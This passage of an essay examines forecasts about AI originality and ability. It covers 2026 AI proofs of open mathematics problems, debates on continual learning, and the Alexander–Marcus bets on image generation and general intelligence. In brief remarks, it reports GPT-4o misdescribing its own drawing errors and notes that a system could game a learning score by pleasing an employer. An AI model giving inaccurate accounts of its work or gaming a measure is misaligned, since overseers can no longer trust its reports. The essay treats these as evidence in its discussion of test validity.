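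Alan Turing answered Lovelace's objection in 1950. He wrote that she had seen no evidence that a machine could be original, but that this didn't mean none could be. He also questioned the standard, since a person's original work might only be a development of what they had been taught. He then considered a weaker version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection came from assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were true, working out the consequences of known facts could never produce anything new.

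Surprise is a poor test, though, because it depends on how much the observer has already thought about the matter. An open problem in mathematics is a better one, because a model can't have memorised a solution nobody has found, and if a program can check the proof, nobody has to take it on trust. But somebody has already posed the problem, and finding a question worth asking may be a different ability from answering it.

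### The forecast of no new insight

By 2023 language models had been trained on far more text than any person could read, so their lack of discoveries seemed odd. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why the models didn't use that knowledge to connect ideas from different fields and discover something. Some critics argued that the method itself was at fault.

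In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued that language models imitate what people have already written. Before the Wright brothers flew, many experts thought powered flight was impossible, and a model trained on those experts' writings would have repeated that view. In *The Einstein AI Model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, expected current methods to produce "yes-men on servers". He thought companies were training models to be like excellent students, who answer questions with known answers, whereas great discoveries come from people who question what everyone else accepts.

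Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A sceptic could still reply that perhaps nobody had seriously tried those problems, or that a similar solution was already in print.

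### What machines and people did in 2026

That reply does not work for the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. This question is a Millennium Prize problem, with a $1 million reward. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

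People chose the problem and built the system, but whether a person also supplied the method is disputed. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a LessWrong forum thread that now includes posts from 2026, summarises an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the problem with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and had released computer-checked proofs of related results. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on or had access to their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. According to Live Science, OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

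If the model did learn the method from those drafts, part of the originality was human. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a proof of blowup with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao describes the proof as heavily AI-assisted, so it doesn't count as a discovery by a machine alone.

OpenAI's next release was less famous but is better evidence of how often a model succeeds. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So people collected the problems and the model did most of the rest, but it solved or made progress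 on only about 9% of them. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, while the others still need human readers to check them.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits its proof to Claude and Alpöge. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The longer version could establish that the hypothesis is true, but it was too long for anyone to read and learn why.

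The clearest case of a machine finding the argument came in December. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved transformation, on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. In a five-page paper that lists it as author, Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

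Taken literally, the forecast that language models would produce no new insight has therefore failed. Lovelace's description doesn't fit these systems either, since nobody knew how to order a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Proving theorems and asking questions

In an essay that Patel quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but finds "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel doesn't dispute this, but replies that if Ord is right, machines solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. As with the pronouns in the Winograd schemas, the task turned out not to need what people had thought it required.

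Still, Wolf had made much the same distinction in March 2025, before any of these results, so Ord is not simply explaining the proofs away. People had posed the questions in all four cases above, and the three famous questions were all more than half a century old. We don't yet know whether a machine can find a question of that quality.

This is hard to test because mathematicians can take decades to decide that a question was good. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests training an AI only on text from before 1700 and seeing how quickly it works out general relativity. That would test Felin and Holweg's argument directly, though a cut-off shortly before Einstein's work would be fairer, because he relied on mathematics and measurements that didn't exist in 1700.

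It is also unclear how well success in mathematics predicts success in other fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

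Patel had offered an explanation for such a gap in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He was puzzled that models had progressed slowly at operating ordinary websites and programs, although it is easy to check whether an agent bought the right item. He argued that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many agents can practise it over and over. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a programming problem, but Amazon will block them if they try to practise on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of popular websites, at some expense, but they can't rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

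Mathematics suits this kind of practice unusually well, so the 2026 results are weak evidence about AI's abilities in politics or business. But some of the skill carries over. Developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems, and Patel points out that these models became useful in many other areas.

### Why a deployed model doesn't keep what it learns

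Practice of this kind happens before a model's release. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer then normally freezes them. All users share the same weights. Whatever a user tells the model goes into its context, the material it can draw on while it answers, which is lost when the session ends. An agent can save notes for the next session, but doing so doesn't change the weights.

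Researchers use "continual learning" narrowly to mean updating a model's weights based on what happens while it is in use, and broadly to mean any way of improving with experience, as an employee does. A system with a good enough memory could improve with experience without updating its weights.

Updating the weights after every session sounds simple, but training extracts very little from each example. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* illustrates this with Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, which learned from 15 trillion tokens. The weights therefore hold

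70 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits

for each token of training text. While the same model reads a conversation, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token, or roughly 35 million times as much. This detailed record is what lets a model learn a user's preference from one correction. But it is too bulky to keep adding to. An hour of video takes up about a million tokens, which at that rate would need some 320 gigabytes.

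The weights are compact, but changing them takes many examples, and a careless update can damage other things the model knows. So companies that do update a model based on how people use it teach it one thing, using data from all their users. The programming tool Cursor, for example, keeps training the model that suggests edits to code. That model learns only which suggestions users accept, and its training draws on over 400 million requests a day. One person's job provides far less data.

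### Patel's forecast

In June 2025 Patel argued that this weakness would delay transformative AI. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning what he and his audience liked, which a model could not do however carefully he wrote the instructions. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student notes on the mistakes.

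He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, under a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He also gave dates, which few forecasters in earlier sections did. He put even odds on an AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds on an AI being able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expected AGI "in the next decade or two". He also used the argument against the AI companies, which were spending heavily to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this work was pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they weren't.

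The dilemma leaves out the possibility that training on particular skills could be a stopgap that earns money and produces systems that help to find a better way of learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz was less sceptical than Patel about many of these points. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, had already replied to the June forecast. He said that research would speed up once AI could outperform the best programmers, so an invention that seemed likely in 2032 might come years sooner. He gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it could match the best human learners.

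### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026 Patel came to accept much the same argument. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks it will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Part of his evidence comes from inside the companies. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, spending on coding agents by the tenth of researchers who used AI most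 rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer, though spending can rise without producing better research.

Patel accepts that AI has been best at the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples. But he thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so solving a long list of conjectures is only part of their job, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. It can test thousands of recipes without a theory of why one works. On this view, AI research can largely do without the ability that Ord finds missing.

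Cindy Wu, whose criticism Patel discusses, objects that somebody has to define a measure of a better model that the system can't cheat. She considers this most of the work of making AGI. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also cites a study he paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from artificial examples, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

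Wu's objection is still strong for the skills Patel worried about. Predicting text is easy to score, but a reliable score for "learns an employer's preferences over six months" would take six months to collect, and a system could raise it by pleasing the employer. Faster research would help least with experiments like that.

### Whether continual learning had arrived

Learning on the job hadn't arrived, at least in the form Patel had in mind. In late November, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor, and that the lack of basic learning abilities made models less productive. The overcrowded chart that Fable 5.1 made for Epoch AI is a similar case.

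Patel still held that AI lacked continual learning, but he changed his mind about what follows from that. In 2025 he treated continual learning as a prerequisite for transformative AI. By November 2026 he thought that AI could automate AI research without it, and that the automated researchers would then produce the broader abilities that people have. Some readers found this circular, because it relies on systems that learn poorly to discover how to learn well. But a researcher can find a method that produces an ability without having that ability. The argument depends on whether the search gives quick and reliable feedback, which was also Wu's point.

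AI learning within a single session had improved more than Patel allowed. He said one of the main differences between people and current AI was how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game. But GPT-6 Astra had matched the human baseline on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in September, when it could keep its earlier reasoning. By then his example needed qualifying, although those games are small and take much less time to finish than a job takes to learn.

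If models can learn so much in a session, a long enough session might be all they need. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* takes this possibility seriously. People often say that new employees become productive only after about six months, so a model with six months of work in its context might never have to change its weights. Patel gives two reasons for doubt, which are that longer contexts need more memory and that models tend to do worse when the context is very long. Amodei had told him that this decline can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, which suggests that skill on short tasks doesn't automatically extend to long ones. Engineering might solve both problems, and designers have already found several ways to reduce the memory needed.

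The same essay describes two ways to move lessons into the weights:

- In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model that has been through a long session acts as the teacher. Training adjusts a fresh copy, which hasn't seen the session, until it makes the same predictions on a real problem as the teacher does. The fresh copy picks up the few useful lessons without memorising the transcript.
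- In what Patel calls dreaming, the model builds a simulation of the user's work and practises in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, would probably beat a human novice after two hours with a new Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week, receive approval, and then pass on what it had learned to the model everyone uses. Anyone could test such a product by comparing an agent that has spent six months in a job with a new copy of the same model that has only the first agent's notes. The experienced agent should clearly do better.

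### Those who still expect a new kind of learning

Steven Byrnes, who researches how AI might come to work like the brain, thinks the current approach will not achieve this. He argues that a system cannot learn continual learning by imitation. Suppose a model trains on everything a physicist wrote over twenty years. It might write convincingly as the physicist did in any of those years. But the physicist's ideas in year 21 will depend on further changes in the physicist's brain, and the model's weights have stopped changing. To match those ideas, the model would have to reproduce years of learning inside its context. Byrnes presents this as a narrow argument that doesn't settle whether further training could turn a language model into a real continual learner, though he believes it couldn't.

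The narrow argument is persuasive about imitation, but language models have not learned by imitation alone since developers added reinforcement learning. During that stage a model updates its weights from its own successes and failures, and it stops learning only because the company freezes the weights before release. The obstacle may be partly commercial. A company that replaces its model every few months has little reason to let each customer's copy develop separately, since every copy would have to start again with the next version.

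In reply to arguments like Byrnes's, Scott Alexander has said that the need for a new method might not delay progress much. The large companies are mostly content to scale up their current methods while those keep working. If the gains ran out, all of them could move their researchers and computers to the search for a new method at once. Nobody has a good way to estimate how long that search would take. But the first GPT was an obscure system in 2018, and seven years later its successors were winning gold medals in mathematics.

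Byrnes doesn't expect long, gradual progress toward superintelligence either. He thinks the new method may exist only in a lot of obscure papers until superintelligence is imminent. So even if he is entirely right about which method will lead there, that is no reason to expect a long wait.

Nathan Lambert, who trains openly available language models, expects slower progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". He expects good ideas to become more valuable as AI takes over carrying them out, so he and Patel disagree mainly about whether AI research will run short of ideas once the engineering is easy.

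## What passing a test shows about an ability

Anyone will be able to check Patel's forecast about a small business's taxes in 2028. He made it because he doubted that AI could learn on the job. But a company could train a model on thousands of tax cases beforehand, and that model might file a perfect return without learning anything from working at the business.

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. A forecast also needs resolution criteria, ideally ones that leave nothing to interpret, so that people who disagree about AI can still agree on who was right. It is hard to have both because the abilities in dispute are broad, while criteria that leave no room for argument usually concern something narrow, such as one set of questions. Narrower criteria give a system more ways to meet them without having the ability.

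The last prediction for the next 12 months in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, is just "AGI 2027", with no criteria for judging it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score this when the report doesn't define AGI. Lee compares it with an expert panel that defines AGI as beating top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. That definition is broad enough to be interesting, but somebody would still have to list the work it covers and run the comparisons.

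Clear criteria can also bias a forecast in AI's favour. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored ten predictions from January and remarked that easily specified tasks are "disproportionately easier for AI systems". This fits the gap in AI's performance between checkable and open-ended tasks, so AI will tend to do better in well-specified bets than at the broader abilities those bets are meant to test.

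### The bet on five pictures

When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, its pictures usually contained the things people asked for but often combined them wrongly. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from described parts.

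Scott Alexander expected such problems to disappear within months. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive, arguing that getting these prompts right required "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence. Vitor offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to test the claim.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms they agreed. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts:

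- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on, as a 3D render
- a farmer who is holding a red basketball inside a cathedral, as pixel art

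The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, on at least three prompts, one or more of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern Branwen, the writer who had tried Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3, would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
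| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, looking back |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Branwen |

People argued over these terms for three years, even though they look very concrete. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory in September 2022. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He also tried Google's Parti, which passed two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh image, one past the limit of ten.

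Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company whose workers rate the output of AI systems, offered to judge. Ten workers looked at each picture. According to Surge AI, a majority accepted only the cat. The workers split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, most of the basketballs looked orange to them, and nobody saw a farmer. Even the cat prompt was ambiguous, because the top hat could belong to the man. Alexander withdrew his claim.

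In the next round, in January 2024, DALL-E 3 came closer, passing two prompts. The third depended on two pictures of the fox. Surge AI showed both to workers who write image descriptions, without giving them the prompt. In one picture they saw a fox in red lipstick, but it was floating beside the astronaut. In the other the astronaut was holding the fox, but they saw a tongue or a cherry instead of lipstick. If the judges had accepted either picture, Alexander would have won. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had given a 90% chance of a win by the end of 2023, as judged by Surge (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022).

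In June 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right, each on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won, though he still had to allow for the picture's overall yellow tint to count the basketball as red.

### What Vitor lost

Vitor lost the $100 bet, but the result shows less about whether his reasoning was wrong. GPT-4o may have some kind of world model, in which case Vitor was right that the task needs one but wrong about how soon AI would have it. Or the five pictures may not require a world model, just as the Winograd schemas turned out not to require common sense. Vitor could also argue that succeeding on five prompts doesn't amount to "truly solving" the problem. But the result is evidence against the view that AI would fail at prompts this difficult until it reached general intelligence, since neither side thinks GPT-4o had reached it.

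Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that image models had improved, but he rejected the first sentence of Alexander's post, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus called this a motte and bailey, an argument in which someone proves a modest claim and then takes credit for a much bolder one.

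Marcus supported this with new prompts. In one, he asked GPT-4o to draw five characters lined up on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. GPT-4o also misdescribed its mistakes when he asked about them. Marcus found half a dozen such failures in under an hour. He predicted that they would still be easy to find in late 2027, because he thought the cause lay in language models themselves.

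Alexander had been less triumphant than this suggests, because his post also reported a failure. He had asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth, and the model didn't get it quite right. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away when a model could plan a picture, draw it in stages and check each stage against the prompt. The two mostly agreed about what GPT-4o could do, but disagreed about whether its remaining errors came from a shortage of something models were steadily gaining or from a limit built into them.

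### Training on the test

Marcus also worried that, because the five prompts had been public for three years, developers could have trained on them by accident or paid people to produce examples that fixed these particular errors. He had stayed out of the bet in 2022 for this reason and had made the same point about the GPT-2 prompts.

*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025), by Marcus's frequent co-author, provides some of the best evidence that the improvement was wider. In July 2025 Davis repeated 17 tests from the previous November, giving the model three tries at each and pointing out its mistakes in between. It had failed 11 in November. This time it failed only four of those 11, and Davis found that even its wrong answers were mostly much closer to correct. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin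 with no bridge, but it still couldn't replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's, and it had trouble with the chain of a bicycle without wheels.

Davis's prompts had also been public, some since 2022, so this doesn't rule out training on published examples. But they had attracted much less attention than the bet, and a developer who wanted to look good would be unlikely to start with prompts about violins. Davis added one new test, a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned, and GPT-4o failed it. That is only one item, and he thought of it because of an earlier failure.

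A more reliable check would use prompts nobody has published. Mathematicians did this in First Proof, a test for which ten researchers each supplied a question they had answered in their own work but not yet published. Nature reports that this reduced the risk of models repeating something from their training. A similar test for pictures would take little work. Running it on old and new models would show how much of the improvement was general, but OpenAI scheduled two of the older ones, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, for retirement in May 2026.

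### How far a pass should move anyone's opinion

The argument between Alexander and Marcus comes down to a number that neither of them gave, which is how often a system *without* the ability would pass. Bayes' rule shows why it matters. If A is the ability, then

P(A given pass) = P(A) · P(pass given A) ÷ [P(A) · P(pass given A) + P(no A) · P(pass given no A)]

Suppose somebody gives a 0.1 chance that an image model has general compositional ability, and thinks a model with that ability would pass the test 95% of the time. If models without it would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the 0.1 to

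0.1 × 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

If models without the ability would pass 70% of the time, because developers have trained on the questions or because there is an easier way to answer them, the result is

0.1 × 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.70) ≈ 0.13

The test and the score are the same in both cases, but in the first a sceptic should conclude that the system more likely than not has the ability, and in the second the sceptic can reasonably remain unconvinced. It would take ten passes on the weak test to match the evidence from one pass on the strong test, and the ten would have to be independent, which they are not if the prompts share the same kind of difficulty.

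The rules of the bet made it fairly easy to pass by luck. A model that gets any given picture right one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one correct picture in ten tries. Its chance of managing this on at least three prompts out of five, enough to win Alexander his $100, is about 77%. Passes could also reflect very different success rates. DALL-E 3 passed on two prompts, getting nine of its ten cats right but only two of its ten farmers.

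GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, getting all five right on the first try. The same unreliable model would have a 0.1⁵ chance of doing that, or one in 100,000. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation, but training on the prompts remains one, because it would also produce first-try successes.

Likewise, a failed test is strong evidence against an ability only if a system that had the ability would seldom fail. Marcus's test with five characters meets this standard, because an ordinary illustrator would draw the bear with three heads, or at least notice that it had two. Several small errors in a technical drawing are harder to interpret, because people who understand the instructions perfectly can still get the drawing wrong.

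Nobody can directly observe how often a system without the ability would pass a test, but researchers can study what the test demands. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, a method that scores tasks on 18 dimensions, such as attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. Researchers use a model's results across many scored tasks to build a profile of its abilities, then use the profile to predict how it will do on tasks it hasn't seen. Both the task scores and the predictions bear on construct validity. The scores can show that a test named for reasoning mostly demands something else. Predicting new results well gives researchers a reason to think the profile describes something real about the model, and a high score on familiar questions can't provide that reason.

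### Newer image models

Models have improved again since the bet ended. In 2022 Marcus discussed how hard it was to get a picture of a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle. Willison chose to post this picture, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but a chain of three unlikely riders is harder than anything in the bet.

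*OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the model took first place in every category of a public ranking within 12 hours of its release. Reasoning before drawing is close to the planning step Alexander had expected to help. A month earlier, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) had argued in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that simple scaling could not produce genuine compositionality. They blamed training data with too few negations, a kind of network they considered unsuited to discrete logic, and scoring methods that reward plausible-looking pictures. If a step of written reasoning solves the problem, they could still be right that scaling alone would not have, much as Kambhampati's group was right about planning.

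In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus examined a bicycle diagram by the new model that somebody had sent him. The diagram labeled the rear brake "seat stay" and a large gear "rear brake", and its label for a spoke pointed at blank space. He then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and got one with part of its gear mechanism inside the back wheel and a rear handlebar shaped like a saddle. He took these errors as proof that the model doesn't understand what the parts do.

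He also granted that the average person couldn't have drawn the tandem either. This weakens the example as evidence about compositionality, since the difficulty lies in knowing how bicycles work. The labels are better evidence, because a model that puts the right words on the wrong parts of a diagram makes the same type of mistake DALL-E 2 made with the lipstick. Labelling was still a problem in August, when Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) discussed a bungled map that somebody had made with OpenAI's tools and used in a presentation.

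Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 therefore still stands, but it has no resolution criteria. "Easy to find" might mean that Marcus can find an error in an hour, or that a member of the public can find one in a week. He said that the GPT-4o errors were obvious even to a teenager, which suggests workable criteria. A searcher would get a fixed amount of time and number of prompts, and an error would count only if most people could see it and a competent illustrator would have avoided it.

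### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Marcus has tried harder than most critics to set terms in advance. In May 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He defined AGI as intelligence that is as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who gave the term its current use, was happy with that definition. But nobody could settle a bet with it, so Marcus adapted five tasks that he and Davis had written for Metaculus. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029.

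Others added money, and within days Wadhwa and Marcus had raised the offer to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022). Musk didn't reply. In June 2024 Marcus added the condition that a single system had to do all three.

On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed a later version of the bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Four of the tasks come from the 2022 list. Marcus and Brundage left out the fifth task on that list, cooking, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots.

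| Task | On the 2022 list? | Wording that needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without errors or spoilers | Yes, in a simpler form | "know when to laugh" |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | "reliably" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries with nothing made up | No | "engaging" |
| Learn the basics of a new video game and solve original puzzles in it | No | "almost any"; "a few minutes or hours" |
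| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | No | "cogent, persuasive" |
| Write over 10,000 lines of code from a plain description | Yes | "reliably"; "bug-free" |
| Write books, both fiction and non-fiction | No | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| Write screenplays | No | "Oscar-caliber" |
| Make scientific discoveries | No | "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | "arbitrary" |
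| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Only there | "competent" |

Marcus and Brundage left judgement to a panel with "broad discretion", whereas Alexander and Vitor had tried to remove the need for it. The panel can consult anyone and take months to decide. It may also decide how general the winning systems are. Ten separate systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is fine. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, even if no company has tried. Marcus and Brundage suggest defining modest cost as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

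These rules make the bet a better measure of general ability, because developers would struggle to prepare for ten such different tasks with narrow fixes. Both men agreed in advance that success on eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. But the rules also mean that nobody can be sure beforehand what the panel will accept.

Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. Each has promised to donate his full stake to charity whatever happens, and the result only decides who picks the charities. The odds are therefore a looser guide to Brundage's confidence than they would be in an ordinary bet, where he would need to think he had at least a 20 in 22 chance, or 91%, of winning for these stakes to be fair. Both men noted that the odds don't indicate how confident Marcus is.

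A loss for Brundage would be weak evidence that AI lacks general ability. The pair describe four of the tasks as being at the limit of what the most proficient people can do, and AI must complete at least two of those for him to win. Most professors, lawyers and programmers couldn't do any of the four. Brundage might still lose even if an AI could do everything an ordinary adult and a good specialist can do.

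The proof task shows how making a criterion precise can change its difficulty. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about "arbitrary" proofs, Marcus and Brundage proposed a test with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics or that the AI can reach with a limited amount of further reading. This makes each paper easier, but the AI has to get all 20 right, and a system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would do that only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The test would probably fail even a very reliable mathematician, whereas Alexander's rules would have let an unreliable image model win. A reader of the 2022 letter had also asked Marcus whether an AI should pass if it produced a valid proof that fitted the description but wasn't the one the mathematician had in mind.

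### Where the ten tasks stand

The panel has until after the end of 2027, and so far the counts of solved tasks come from Marcus and outside observers. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) forecast with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he judged that forecast correct and added that the true number might be none. An outside check, *2025 in AI predictions*, agreed that the forecast was correct but said that AI could perhaps already pass the reading task. On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

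That count was harsh even then, at least for video games. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June, perhaps not much longer than a ten-year-old would need. The bet requires only the basics, but in a new game, and the internet is full of Pokémon guides. Agents did worse at *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that is newer and harder. Using software built specially for the game, they won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up. A week after Marcus's post, GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 strengthened the case, but those games are small, and the panel will have to decide whether they cover "almost any" video game.

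Marcus also wrote six days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a judge could reasonably treat a Millennium Prize problem as the equivalent. It is harder to judge whether the proof is "paradigm-shifting", because, as Ord might object, solving a famous old problem may not change how people think. The judge would also have to consider the dispute over Buckmaster's drafts, since another condition is "little or no human involvement". That dispute does not affect the December proof about invariant subspaces, but whether that proof is paradigm-shifting is also open to question.

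The computer-checked versions of these proofs also suggest that AI is close to doing the proof task, and may already be able to do it. Strictly, the task requires AI to convert other people's published proofs and to succeed 20 times out of 20.

Writing looks further off. In January, the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI probably wouldn't write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal in 2026. By August AI had found proofs good enough for one, but readers doubted that it could explain them well enough. The forecaster called the result ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit", and mentioned in passing that the agents' writing was still poor. If they can't write up their own theorems, they are a long way from writing prize-winning novels and screenplays. Marcus's main objection on the obituaries and legal briefs is that models still make things up. The meaning of "bug-free" code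 is clear, but nobody can establish by testing alone that 10,000 lines contain no bugs.

Marcus wrote both versions of his list as measures of general intelligence, but forecasters have expected AI to pass one and fail the other. An undated snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gives Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage. It also gives a 96% chance that AI will do more than two of the five 2022 tasks before 2030, which is roughly what Musk would have needed to win. The later date and lower bar for the 2022 tasks explain some of the difference.

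## Moving the goalposts or correcting a bad test

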